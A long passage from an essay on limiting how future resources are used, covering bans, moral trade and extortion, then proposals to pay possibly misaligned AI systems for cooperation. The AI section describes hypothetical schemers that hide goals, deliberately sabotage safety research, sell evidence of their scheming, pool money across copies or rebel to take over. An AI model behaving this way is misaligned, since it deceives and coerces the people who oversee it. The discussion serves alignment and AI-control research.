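Often nobody will know whether a running program is suffering. If there is a 1% chance that a trillion such programs are in pain, the expected number of victims is ten billion. An owner who can get the same work from software that doesn't raise this doubt loses little by switching, so a temporary ban on the doubtful programs is reasonable. A ban on creating any digital people would be harder to defend.

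An owner could also endanger others without hurting anyone or building a weapon. MacAskill warns that digital beings with full voting rights could soon outnumber human voters, because their population would grow faster. In a country with 200 million voters, an owner who created 201 million loyal digital citizens could control every election. The other citizens would have good reason to object, but the danger comes from the voting rules, not from the new citizens' existence. A rule about how newly created people gain votes would deal with the danger and still let them live. Anyone who proposes banning a use as dangerous should have to explain how it could hurt someone. Otherwise people could call any unpopular way of life a threat to society.

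The blissful minds, which MacAskill calls "happiness machines", harm nobody if they feel as good as their owner believes. Hedonists, who think that wellbeing depends only on good and bad experiences, might consider these minds almost the best possible use of a galaxy, while people who think a good life also requires knowledge, friendship or achievement might see almost no value in them. These critics would still have their own galaxies, and their complaint is that someone else is wasting an opportunity.

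### Mill and Dworkin on disapproval

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others". Neither the person's own good nor other people's disgust justifies force. Mill thought a believer's attachment to an opinion should count for more than a stranger's offence at it, just as an owner's wish to keep a purse counts for more than a thief's wish to take it. His principle would allow bans on torture and lethal viruses, but not on happiness machines.

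Mill applied this to Mormon polygamy, which he thought unfair to women, but he opposed a campaign to suppress it as long as the people involved consented and could leave. The American government suppressed it anyway. Forethought recounts that in 1890, under heavy federal pressure, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and that most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If people can come to accept a moral rule because somebody forced it on them, their later agreement is weak evidence that the rule was right. A ban in an early deal could likewise shape the opinions of the people who later review it.

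The harm principle depends on who counts as "others" and what counts as harm. Mill supported laws against cruelty to animals. A harder problem is that people suffer real distress when they learn about conduct they hate. *Moral Market Design* (Krauss 2019) cites a proposal by Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein that regulators count people's distress at others' suffering, and estimate it from what they would pay to prevent that suffering. If distress at any conduct counted as harm, the principle would forbid whatever upset enough people, which Mill wanted to avoid.

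Ronald Dworkin gave a different reason for ignoring such distress in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what someone will have or do, from external preferences, about what other people will have or do. Suppose a town can build either a theatre or a swimming pool. Fifty people want to use the theatre and 40 want to use the pool. Another 20 would use neither, but vote for the pool because they think the theatre is immoral. The pool wins by 60 votes to 50. Dworkin objected that the theatregoers lose because others look down on how they live, even though the town owes everyone equal concern. He also called this a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from those 20 votes as well as their own.

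The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that each of the 110 people has one vote, so nobody counts twice, and that ignoring the 20 would mean not counting them at all. His reply seems right about the arithmetic, but it does not refute Dworkin's point about equal concern.

Applying Dworkin's idea to future resources creates another problem. Suppose the 20 people oppose the theatre because it mistreats its performing animals. Their preference is still external, and if the town ignores it, no vote will count on the animals' behalf. The same would happen to digital minds without political rights. A rule that disregards external preferences therefore has to count the victims' own interests.

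### Sen's conflict between liberty and agreement

Disapproval can cause trouble even when everyone agrees. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen considered rules for turning individual rankings of outcomes into a social ranking. He asked for a rule that meets three conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
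- At least two people each have some private matter that they alone decide, so that society follows their ranking of at least one pair of outcomes.

Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always leave some outcome that no other outcome beats.

His example involves two people, usually called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

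| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers that nobody does, so society ranks "nobody" above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so society ranks "Lewd" above "nobody".
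3. Both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so society ranks "Prude" above "Lewd".

Now "Prude" beats "Lewd", "Lewd" beats "nobody", and "nobody" beats "Prude". Whichever outcome society picks, its own rules rank another one higher.

The general proof also covers two people who decide separate matters. Suppose Ann decides between x and y, and Bob between z and w. Ann ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z from best to worst, and Bob ranks them y, z, w, x. Both prefer w to x and y to z. Ann's right puts x above y, and Bob's puts z above w. So w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w, which is again a circle. If both rights concern the same pair of outcomes, they conflict whenever Ann and Bob disagree about that pair.

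Dworkin's distinction suggests one way out. Prude and Lewd agree in step 3 only because each cares about what the other reads. If society ignores such preferences, their agreement no longer counts. Lewd then reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would have preferred the reverse.

Another solution is to let people trade their rights. Lewd promises not to read the book, and in return Prude promises to read it. Each gives up a decision that was his to make, and both prefer the result to what would have happened otherwise. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a version in which people waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less. Prude therefore waives his right, which removes step 1 and breaks the circle.

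Sen doubted that such contracts would work well. Prude would be tempted to pretend to read, and Lewd might read in secret. Anyone who checked on them would have to invade the privacy that their rights were supposed to protect. The trade also depends on who holds the rights at the start. If Prude could forbid Lewd to read, nobody would read the book, which is Prude's favourite outcome, so he would have no reason to trade. A ban based on moral objection therefore gives the objector what he would otherwise have had to bargain for.

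An ownership-only deal could not include Prude and Lewd's contract, which is entirely about use.

### Preparing a hated use to collect payment

Once people can sell a promise not to do something, they may threaten to do things they never wanted to do. Sachs's *Saving Toby* describes a 2005 website whose owner posted pictures of a pet rabbit and announced that he would eat it on 30 June unless readers sent him $50,000. By early May he claimed to have raised more than $28,000. He apparently spared the rabbit that day, then demanded 100,000 sales of his book instead. American extortion laws mostly cover threats to other people and their property, so they did not clearly forbid this threat.

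Sachs distinguishes such threats from honest offers by asking why the owner would go ahead. Suppose someone plans to mow the lawn early on Sunday because they have errands in the afternoon, and offers to wait if the neighbours pay. If the neighbours turn out to like the noise, this person still has a reason to mow early, but someone who chose the hour only to annoy them into paying no longer does.

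The difference is large, but the bargaining can look almost the same to an outside observer. In this invented example, the objectors would pay up to 100 units to prevent a use, and the two sides split any gain equally.

| | Owner who wants the use | Owner who wants only the payment |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner gets from going ahead | 20 | −5 |
| Most the objectors would pay | 100 | 100 |
| What they pay | 60 | 47.5 |

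The owner who wants the use gives up something worth 20 units, and each side ends up 40 units better off than if the use had gone ahead. The owner who only makes a threat gives up nothing of value, and the objectors give him 47.5 units just to get back to where they would have been if he had never thought of the threat. He has to convince them that he would accept a loss of 5 units to carry it out, but he could do that by starting construction or by handing the decision to an AI system that is committed to going ahead.

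In *Strategic Spillovers*, Kelly gives examples of people who did more than threaten. In nineteenth-century Chicago, speculators bought empty lots in residential areas and announced plans for smelly livery stables so that the neighbours would buy them out. More recently, factories in China could earn carbon credits worth $300,000 for each ton of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, that they destroyed. Making and destroying a ton cost about $5,000. In 2010 the United Nations stopped issuing credits to five Chinese projects while it investigated whether they were producing the gas to earn the credits.

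Kelly concludes that bargaining tends to encourage such schemes, because the prospect of payment motivates them. Banning every activity that people could exploit in this way would also stop those who had good reasons for it. Courts could try to judge motives, as Krauss notes they already do with "spite fences", which owners put up to annoy a neighbour or extract money. *Counterfactual Trust* illustrates the difficulty with the example of a neighbour who proposes an extension that would block an ocean view.

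It is very hard for anyone else to know whether the neighbour wants the extra room or only wants money. It would be harder still with stars, because nobody has a record of using them and no court could question the government of a great power.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) considers someone who starts eating meat in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this could cancel much of the benefit of such payments but not make things worse overall, because people would stop offering money if they believed it did more harm than good. That may be too optimistic, since each person who paid to save the rabbit could see the benefit, while the harm from encouraging the next threat fell on everybody.

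### Threats that destroy value

An owner who threatens to do something terrible may carry out the threat. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. If Bob refuses, the animals may suffer. If he gives in, Alice uses his resources for things he considers worthless. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

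Even rare threats could do great damage. Suppose that owners spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats they can and the other 99% on good things. If a bad use of a unit counts w times as much as a good one, the value left, as a share of the best possible, is

0.99 − 0.01w.

| Weight of bad uses against good ones | Value left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | −1% |

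The cases with weights of 1 and 100 are MacAskill's. In draft work, he gives suffering roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness, which would make the loss serious but not overwhelming. People who give suffering much more weight could reasonably regard threats as the greatest danger of a future with many owners. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

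MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth and doubt that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. Still, their analysis gives another reason to ban uses with victims. If the law reliably stopped Alice from mistreating animals, her threat to do so would be empty. She could still threaten to destroy something beautiful or withhold some benefit, but they expect such threats to give her less leverage for the same sacrifice.

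### Trade and compromise instead of a ban

In Ord's main example of moral trade, Victoria cares about animals and Paul cares about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other considers important. People with opposite views can trade too. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights group and another plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control group, they can instead give the $2,000 to a charity they both like.

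These trades require Victoria to trust that Paul is keeping his promise and that he would not have given up meat anyway. Contracts and inspections help with the first but not the second.

Future owners could gain much more. Forethought imagines a majority who want a comfortable, familiar society and a minority who want as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. The prospects are worse when both sides want as many resources as they can get for incompatible purposes. For example, two groups have little to offer each other if each wants the whole universe to worship its own god.

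Trade, unlike a ban, is also open to free riding. Stopping a use that people hate is a moral public good, so each objector may wait for the others to pay. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, notes that people become less willing to compromise on sacred values when offered cash, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value in return. Krauss would limit paid promises to people who see nothing morally important in what they give up, so an omnivore could sell a promise not to eat meat, but a believer could not sell a promise to stop praying.

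Tomasik is more interested in compromise between groups that would otherwise fight for control. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning everything. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side. But they might agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need. If each side values that outcome at 60, both do better than they could expect to by fighting.

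In another of his examples, a company trains robots with a very effective algorithm that makes the robots suffer. Campaigners want to ban it. After a long fight, legislators allow the algorithm only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. To see why both sides might accept this, suppose the company has 100 robots. The algorithm adds 20 units of profit for each of ten robots and 1 unit for each of the others, and the campaigners rate the suffering at 5 units per robot.

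| Rule | Added profit | Suffering, as campaigners rate it |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 290 | 500 |
| Even chance of no limit or a total ban | 145 on average | 250 on average |
| Committee allows the ten most profitable cases | 200 | 50 |
| Total ban | 0 | 0 |

Both sides prefer the committee to an even chance of winning outright. But the robots took no part in the bargain, and ten of them still suffer for the company's profit. Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect the power of those who make them. If the campaigners had only a 10% chance of winning, for example, the company would expect 261 units from fighting and would reject this committee.

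Britain made a similar bargain when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing. The payment helped pass the law, but few people today would say the owners deserved it. When a use has clear victims, a compromise is much worse than a ban, but it is worth accepting if a ban isn't achievable. An early deal may be an unusually good chance for a full ban, because no company yet profits from the practice. For uses that people merely object to, trade is usually better than a ban, since it makes the objectors weigh their disapproval against what they would give up.

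### When a majority bans the best uses

Forethought worries that majority rule could prevent the most valuable futures, because a majority might ban something that it cares little about but that a minority values enormously. If 90 owners would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from a ban and 10 would each lose 50, the ban would pass easily, even though the losses would total 500 units and the gains only 90.

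Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. To a hedonist, these laws may ban the best goods that money can buy. The comparison is debatable, because the drugs carry some risks and legislators had reasons besides disgust. But it shows how a fairly free society could forbid an intense good without most people feeling any loss. Majorities would be especially likely to ban the best uses of the universe if those uses seem strange or repellent at first, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think they might.

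One remedy is quadratic voting, which Krauss discusses. It lets people express how strongly they feel by buying votes, and the total price is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs $1 and ten cost $100. People who care 50 times as much would buy roughly 50 times as many votes, and the minority in the example would win by about 500 to 90. However, rich voters could still buy more votes than poor ones, and victims who owned nothing would have none.

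How widely a ban applies also matters. Suppose that each society has an even chance of banning some valuable use, independently of the others. Under a single law for everyone, there is a 50% chance of losing that use everywhere. With ten separate societies, the chance is only about 0.1%. But if the use is torture, the same odds make it almost certain that at least one of the ten societies will allow it. This is a good reason for universal bans on uses that have victims, and for letting each society set its own rules about uses that people merely dislike. An early deal between great powers could establish the universal bans.

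### What belongs on a list of banned uses

A short, fixed list of banned uses would suit the clearest cases, such as deliberately causing extreme suffering. Before people know what they will own, few would give up anything they want by accepting such a ban. Later, some owners may profit from a cruel practice and use their power to defend it, and its victims may have none. The ban would also make it harder to use cruelty as a threat, whether the owner was a government, a person or an AI system with abhorrent aims.

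Permanently banning a longer list of uses could be a mistake because people have done so little moral thinking. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. People who agree today about what is wrong may disagree after more reflection. They will also learn new facts, perhaps including which kinds of software can suffer.

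A list that can be revised after later reflection would allow for this, and waiting to use distant resources often wastes little. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so leaving it unused for a century wastes about a hundred-millionth of its life. A century of suffering can't be undone, so it makes sense to ban doubtful uses temporarily when the possible victims are numerous, and to lift the ban if evidence shows that the uses are harmless. Moorhouse suggests that the parties let a trusted future AI model settle an open question. This could help here, because whether a certain program suffers is a narrower question than what makes a future good.

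Doing such reviews quickly is risky. Stefan Torges wrote a November 2026 essay on how long moral reflection should take, which Forethought sums up with the line "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." If he is right, people may need much longer to change their values than to receive good advice. Another risk is that the people with the most to gain from a revision may control it. The parties could reduce that risk by fixing the grounds for a ban in advance and allowing only the list of banned uses to change. A reviewer could then add a use if they find victims or a serious danger, and remove one if they find neither. People would still disagree about some cases, such as whether contented servants are victims.

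A use should not go on either kind of list just because people object to it morally. Objections contradict each other, as the dispute over settling the stars shows, and a majority's objections could rule out the best uses. Letting an objection block a neighbour's plans would also invite a new kind of extortion, in which people claim to be outraged by a harmless project and then sell their permission.

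Some objections that most people once dismissed were right. Opponents of slavery were a small minority in many societies that practised it, and MacAskill notes that past wrongs were often not obvious even to their victims. An objection from a few people can therefore be a good reason to investigate whether a use has victims, even though it is not enough to justify a ban.

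## Payments to AI systems and what they may be spent on

Several researchers propose paying AI systems that may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, to cooperate instead of trying to seize power. A payment can only motivate such a system if it buys something the system wants, and that could be something nobody would otherwise fund. Some deals would require people to pay for uses of resources that they disapprove of. People may have to tolerate such uses by a neighbour, but they rarely have to pay for them.

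An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, the stock example, might spend its payment on a factory that would be pointless but mostly harmless. Another might want to run thousands of copies of itself in positions of power or, far worse, to rule over digital minds and torment them. A company that promised to let all its AIs spend their payments however they liked would be committed to financing these projects too.

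Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) explains why a company might pay a misaligned AI. If the AI openly pursued its own goals, people would quickly modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by attempting a rebellion that fails. Payment would give it more to lose, and in return the company could ask it to admit its real goals, point out security flaws or stop deliberately doing poor work on safety research. Such a deal doesn't require the AI to be conscious. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs only have to "act like they're able to make deals".

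### What the proposals would allow

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, considers deals with AIs that hide their aims but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The AI company would give a foundation money earmarked for a particular AI, which could spend it "however it wishes as long as it isn't harmful". Trustees would represent the AI and decide on the spending with it. They might buy computing time for it to reflect on its values, give to its favourite cause, or save the money and one day launch space probes. Most of the money would stay invested until society was stable and people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

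The trustees may not do anything illegal or actively endanger humanity, but these limits don't rule out all harm. They might allow a lawful project that made digital minds suffer. Stastny and colleagues partly address this by saying that deals work best with AIs that do not want anything people find deeply abhorrent.

Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, imagines a simpler and much larger offer. An AI that produced convincing evidence of its own misalignment could spend $1 billion however it wanted, as long as this did not raise the risk of an AI takeover. Read literally, this condition would allow the AI to spend the money on cruelty that did not raise that risk. Finnveden probably intends something stricter, since he also writes of helping AIs with "harmless" wishes.

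Forethought wants payments to be as flexible as possible, because nobody knows what a misaligned AI will want, but it would subject the AI's requests to "careful vetting". It does not say what the vetting should rule out, and it relies heavily on the payments being small.

In an earlier proposal, *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, Davidson (2023) suggests different rules for immediate and later payments. An AI that admits to being misaligned would immediately get a payment that "cannot pose risks", such as computing time in a secure environment or money for a cause it cares about. Once people have solved AI alignment and become extremely rich, they would give AIs that had cooperated a huge amount of "whatever the AI wants".

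This timing makes sense for limits that prevent a takeover, such as a rule against spending to gain power, because a wealthy AI is less threatening once people can reliably keep control. But limits that protect victims, such as a rule against cruelty, should not expire, because victims would suffer just as much after the transition as before it.

### Freedom and influence

Pan sorts payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they give it. The examples in the table are illustrative.

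| | Little long-term influence | Much long-term influence |
|---|---|---|
| Little freedom | A promise not to run the AI on tasks it dislikes | A very large donation to one approved cause |
| Much freedom | A small sum to spend this week | Company shares to sell and spend as it likes |

An AI that only cares about the near future will mostly be content with payments in the left-hand column, while an ambitious AI will want those in the right. Nearly all AIs should prefer more freedom in how they spend, since money is useful for almost any goal, though an AI that expects someone to confiscate its money will place little value on it. Shares that the AI can spend freely are the most attractive payment to an ambitious AI and also the most likely to help it take over.

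A company can make a payment safer by restricting either what the AI buys or how much influence it gains. The billion-dollar payment Finnveden discusses would need strict checks, because that much money can buy a lot of influence. The small payments Forethought discusses could come with far fewer restrictions. But even an AI with only a week to spend its money could pay people to campaign for its interests for years, so short-term payments also need a cap or some review.

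Pan also considers an AI with both acceptable and abhorrent aims. People might be willing to pay for the acceptable ones, but only if the AI could credibly promise not to use its new influence for the abhorrent ones, or if the payment left it with too little freedom or influence to pursue them. (If the AI already had its own money, a payment for acceptable aims could free that money for abhorrent ones.) If all its aims were abhorrent, people might reasonably refuse to deal with it, even if that left a higher risk of a later AI taking over. But they would first have to be quite sure that the later AI's aims were better, which Pan thinks is unlikely.

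A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that the company could also vary its offer according to the AI's values, for example by paying much more to AIs that value every unit of resources equally. A company that paid more to AIs with acceptable aims would have less need to restrict spending, but every AI would then have a reason to claim such aims.

### How much limits add to the price

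Forethought recommends training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Its main example is an AI with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars. However rich it becomes, its utility never exceeds 1. Suppose that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the AI a practically unlimited fortune and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Rebelling then has an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will really pay it x dollars, it cooperates when

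0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

The payment x must be more than 100 × ln(51), or $393.18, which Forethought rounds up to $394. An AI that trusted people less than 50% would refuse any sum, because even an infinite payment would be worth less than 0.5 to it.

Forethought does not calculate how much limits on use would cost, but its model makes the calculation easy. If the rules stop the AI from buying what it most wants, and each dollar it spends on permitted things is worth half as much to it, the company has to pay twice as much, about $786. If no permitted use is worth anything to the AI, no payment will be enough.

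A reviewer who might refuse the AI's request altogether instead reduces the AI's chance of getting anything. If the chance of refusal is r, the 51% in the formula becomes 0.51 × (1 − r). The table also shows results for an AI with 90% trust in the offer.

| Effect of the limit | Payment needed at 51% trust | Payment needed at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $393 | $81 |
| Each dollar is worth half as much to the AI | $786 | $162 |
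| Each dollar is worth a hundredth as much | $39,318 | $8,109 |
| 10% chance that the reviewer refuses everything | No sum works | $96 |
| No permitted use has any value to the AI | No sum works | No sum works |

At 51% trust, even a 2% chance that a request will be refused makes a deal impossible. A risk-averse AI would therefore accept a strict, predictable rule in return for more money, but it might reject a mild rule that a reviewer could apply unpredictably. The AI would lose much less from a refusal if it could make another request.

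Forbidding one of several aims can also make a deal impossible, however large the payment, unless the AI trusts the offer more. Suppose an AI can get at most 70% of its possible utility from acceptable aims and 30% from a cruel one, and more success at one does not make up for failure at the other. At 51% trust, a payment that excludes the cruel aim is worth at most 0.7 × 0.51, or about 0.36, so the AI rebels. At 90% trust, the payment is worth up to 0.63, and about $158 is enough to prevent rebellion.

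These figures come from a single utility function, and real AIs will not follow it exactly. Forethought acknowledges this and recommends paying tens to thousands of times the minimum to allow for error. A company that took this advice could impose many limits on spending and still offer enough for the AI to cooperate. If it paid $39,400, for example, the AI would cooperate even if the limits reduced the value of each dollar to a hundredth of normal.

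### AIs that value every unit equally

Limits make a deal much harder to reach when an AI values every unit of resources equally. If such an AI had a 50% chance of taking everything, it would demand more than half of all resources, even if it fully trusted the offer. If limits halved the value of the payment, even all the resources in the universe would be worth no more to it than the gamble. Even without limits, it would demand more than 98% if it saw only a 51% chance that the offer would be honored.

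A much weaker AI might still accept a limited payment. Davidson compares what an AI gains from compensation with how much its own rebellion would change the outcome. Suppose that people have an 80% chance of staying in control if the AI rebels and an 81% chance if it cooperates, and that the AI would get everything in a takeover. By Davidson's formula, a payment that the AI fully trusts has to be worth only 1/81 as much to it as getting everything, or about 1.2%. If limits on spending halved the payment's value to the AI, the payment would have to be twice as large, or about 2.5%.

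Paying an AI 2.5% of the universe is possible in principle, but no company owns that much or can promise it on behalf of everyone else. People who want to restrict what AIs buy therefore have a strong reason to make deals early, with AIs that have little chance of succeeding on their own.

Limits on use also make it harder to keep a promise to compensate an AI for whatever it gave up. Finnveden's Redwood Research essay *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies make a serious effort to ensure that AIs don't regret helping them. If the permitted uses are worth little to an AI with horrible aims, the company would owe it more money than it would owe an AI with harmless aims. A comment on the essay suggests a maximum payment, since a company probably could not repay an AI that had given up an 80% chance of taking over the world.

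### Do limits make promises less credible?

AIs already have good reasons to distrust offers of payment. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AIs in tests, and that developers have extensive control over what AIs see and believe. An AI also can't sue a company that breaks its promise.

Limits on spending give the company another way to avoid honoring the deal, because it could accept the AI's help and then object to everything the AI wanted to buy. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes deals in which people pay years later, after verifying that the AI complied and that it would spend the resources acceptably. If nobody defines "acceptable" beforehand, the AI has to guess the moral views of people in a very different society. The AI could reasonably treat this as an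 extra chance of getting nothing, and in Forethought's model no amount of money can offset that kind of uncertainty.

A promise with no limits may be even harder to believe. An AI trained on human writing will know that people would be reluctant to finance torture, and that a government might stop a company from doing so. Stastny and colleagues warn that implausibly high offers can reduce credibility, and implausibly permissive ones probably can too.

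Suppose an AI has 51% trust in an unlimited payment but 60% trust in one that can't be spent on cruelty or weapons. Even if these limits halve the value of each dollar, the necessary payment falls from $393 to 200 × ln(6), or about $358. This example assumes a gain in trust that nobody has measured, but it shows that limits can make a deal cheaper.

A company that wants to impose limits without losing trust should publish a short list of forbidden uses before the AI agrees to anything. If the company refuses a request, it should leave the money in the AI's fund, so that the AI can request something else and the company gains nothing by refusing. Stastny and colleagues' foundation makes this fairly easy, because the money has already left the company.

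### Are small payments safe without limits?

At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 today is worth about 10 cents a day. Forethought compares such wages to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to his generals. The generals already command troops, so wine hardly improves their chances in a coup, but it may make them less inclined to attempt one. Similarly, misaligned AIs may be running companies and advising world leaders whether or not anyone pays them. Very risk-averse AIs would also struggle to turn a small wage into a fortune because they would avoid risky investments.

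This is a convincing reply to the worry that one AI will use its wages to take over, but it is less convincing for many copies. Forethought recommends paying each running copy, since a copy may not care about money that goes to the others. If the copies did share a goal, however, they could pool the money. A million copies paid the minimum of $394 each would have $394 million, or $394 billion if paid 1,000 times the minimum. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million per copy, even without a safety margin. Limiting the total that copies may pool would be more useful here than closely reviewing each purchase.

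An AI could harm others even with a small payment. A few hundred dollars buys a good deal of computing time, and if programs can suffer, that might be enough to make many of them suffer. The small size of payments is a good reason to relax rules against gaining power, but an AI still has no more right to be cruel than any other owner.

Developers may be able to give some AIs what they want without paying them. Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), argues that unintended preferences that people can satisfy cheaply are dangerous only when evading the developer's control is the AI's best way to fulfil them. For example, if an AI wanted a high score on its tasks, the company could record one. The AI would then have no money to misuse, so spending rules would be unnecessary.

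Forethought considers paying all AIs in "points" of this kind, which would be cheap and perfectly safe to hand over. Points are in effect the strictest possible limit on use, because they can't be spent on anything. But an AI might learn to care about points and still care about paperclips, and only real resources would give it a reason not to rebel to get them.

### What free spending reveals

Letting an AI spend money freely can also show what it really wants. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a co-author suggests giving an AI $1,000 and watching what it buys. The co-author compares this to an employer giving $10 million, with no conditions, to an employee who claims to care only about the company's success. If the employee hands the money back and works just as hard as before, the claim is probably true.

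Paying first also answers an objection raised in the same discussion, that rewarding confessions would encourage AIs to misbehave to have something to confess. *Transformer* gives the example of an AI that schemes, keeps the evidence and sells each piece for $5,000.

Strict limits on what an AI may buy would spoil the payment as a test of what it wants. If an AI could only choose among approved charities, one that wanted paperclips might pick the same charity as one that wanted to help people. The company could ask what the AI would buy without limits, but an AI that expected a refusal would gain nothing by revealing a forbidden wish, and might fear that the company would retrain it. To encourage honesty, the company could promise AIs that name a forbidden wish a larger payment to spend on their next choice, but this would reward them for inventing terrible wishes.

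So far, AIs in small experiments have asked for things that people already fund. *Transformer* describes a test in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, and offered it up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, but offering money had no more effect than offering a chance to take its objection to Fish. The researchers donated the $4,000. Marginal Revolution's *The Strange, Strange World of Alignment Training* (2025) lists $2,000 for an AI safety centre that Claude preferred, $1,500 for animal charities and $500 for global development.

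In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) split a small bounty among several reports by Google's Gemini models. One model asked for computing time to test itself for bias, and another asked for donations to alignment research. The experimenters met the requests.

These results are encouraging about the models' stated wishes, but nobody had to refuse a request, so they provide little evidence of how AIs respond to limits. An AI might also request a respectable charity because it expects people to approve. *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, a 2026 experiment plan, would let an AI direct $100 to a foundation of its choice for each misalignment it finds. Researchers could extend the experiment by offering some AIs the same amount to spend on anything harmless and comparing how many problems each group reports.

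### Who may decide what an AI buys

The company that makes the offer is a poor judge of the AI's requests. It saves money by refusing them, unless the money has already gone into a fund. It may also approve something dangerous because it badly needs the AI's help. Most of the people who would bear the risk of a bad decision are outside the company and have not authorised it to accept that risk for them.

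Trustees would reduce the conflict of interest. Stastny and colleagues note that the AI would then mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the company. However, the trustees would have to promote the AI's interests and also protect everyone else from it, and these duties could conflict. It would be better if trustees argued for the AI's requests and a separate body vetoed only those that broke published rules. A legislature or public regulator would have more authority than a company to write these rules, although the AI might reasonably worry that a later government would change them.

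Stastny and colleagues also suggest leaving the exact terms to a future superintelligent AI, which could work out what both sides would have agreed to under ideal conditions. By then it might be clear whether the programs an AI wanted to run could suffer. However, the AI being paid would have to cooperate now in return for a decision by a system that does not yet exist, so this approach is better suited to settling doubtful cases than to determining the whole payment.

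Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, would go further and give AIs the right to own property and make contracts, as corporations can, whether or not the AIs are conscious. An AI could then sue for its wages, and ordinary law would restrict its spending as it does anyone else's. These rights would make promises to AIs much more credible. But ordinary law was written for human owners, who cannot copy themselves a million times, and it does little to protect digital minds. Legislators would have to fill those gaps before ordinary law could replace special limits on what AIs buy.

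## Past agreements that limited use

Governments have written limits on use into agreements about territory and technology for more than a century. They sometimes also settled who owned the resource and sometimes deliberately left that open, so these agreements are a rough test of Moorhouse's two proposals. States have several times agreed on rules before they knew what a resource was worth, though no agreement has yet covered the division of a star system.

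### Svalbard, Antarctica and outer space

Three treaties combine ownership and use in different ways.

| Treaty | Ownership | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Svalbard Treaty (1920) | Norway has full sovereignty (Article 1) | No naval bases, fortifications or warlike use (Article 9); citizens of all member states may fish, hunt and mine on equal terms (Articles 2 and 3) |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Existing claims are frozen and new ones forbidden (Article IV) | Peaceful purposes only (Article I); no nuclear explosions or radioactive waste (Article V) |
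| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | No country may appropriate any part of space (Article II) | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit; peaceful purposes only on the Moon and other celestial bodies (Article IV) |

Svalbard is a group of Arctic islands that belonged to no country in 1920, although companies from several countries were mining coal there. Germany and Soviet Russia both had interests in the islands but took no part in negotiating the Svalbard Treaty, because Germany had just lost the First World War and Russia was in a civil war.

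Norway kept the islands after both powers recovered. In 1944 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded joint control of them while Soviet troops were driving the Germans out of northern Norway. Norway discussed a joint defence arrangement, but its parliament rejected the idea in 1947, and the Soviet Union dropped the demand. The Soviet Union already had the right to mine coal there and a promise that nobody would build a naval base, so it may have had less reason to press the dispute.

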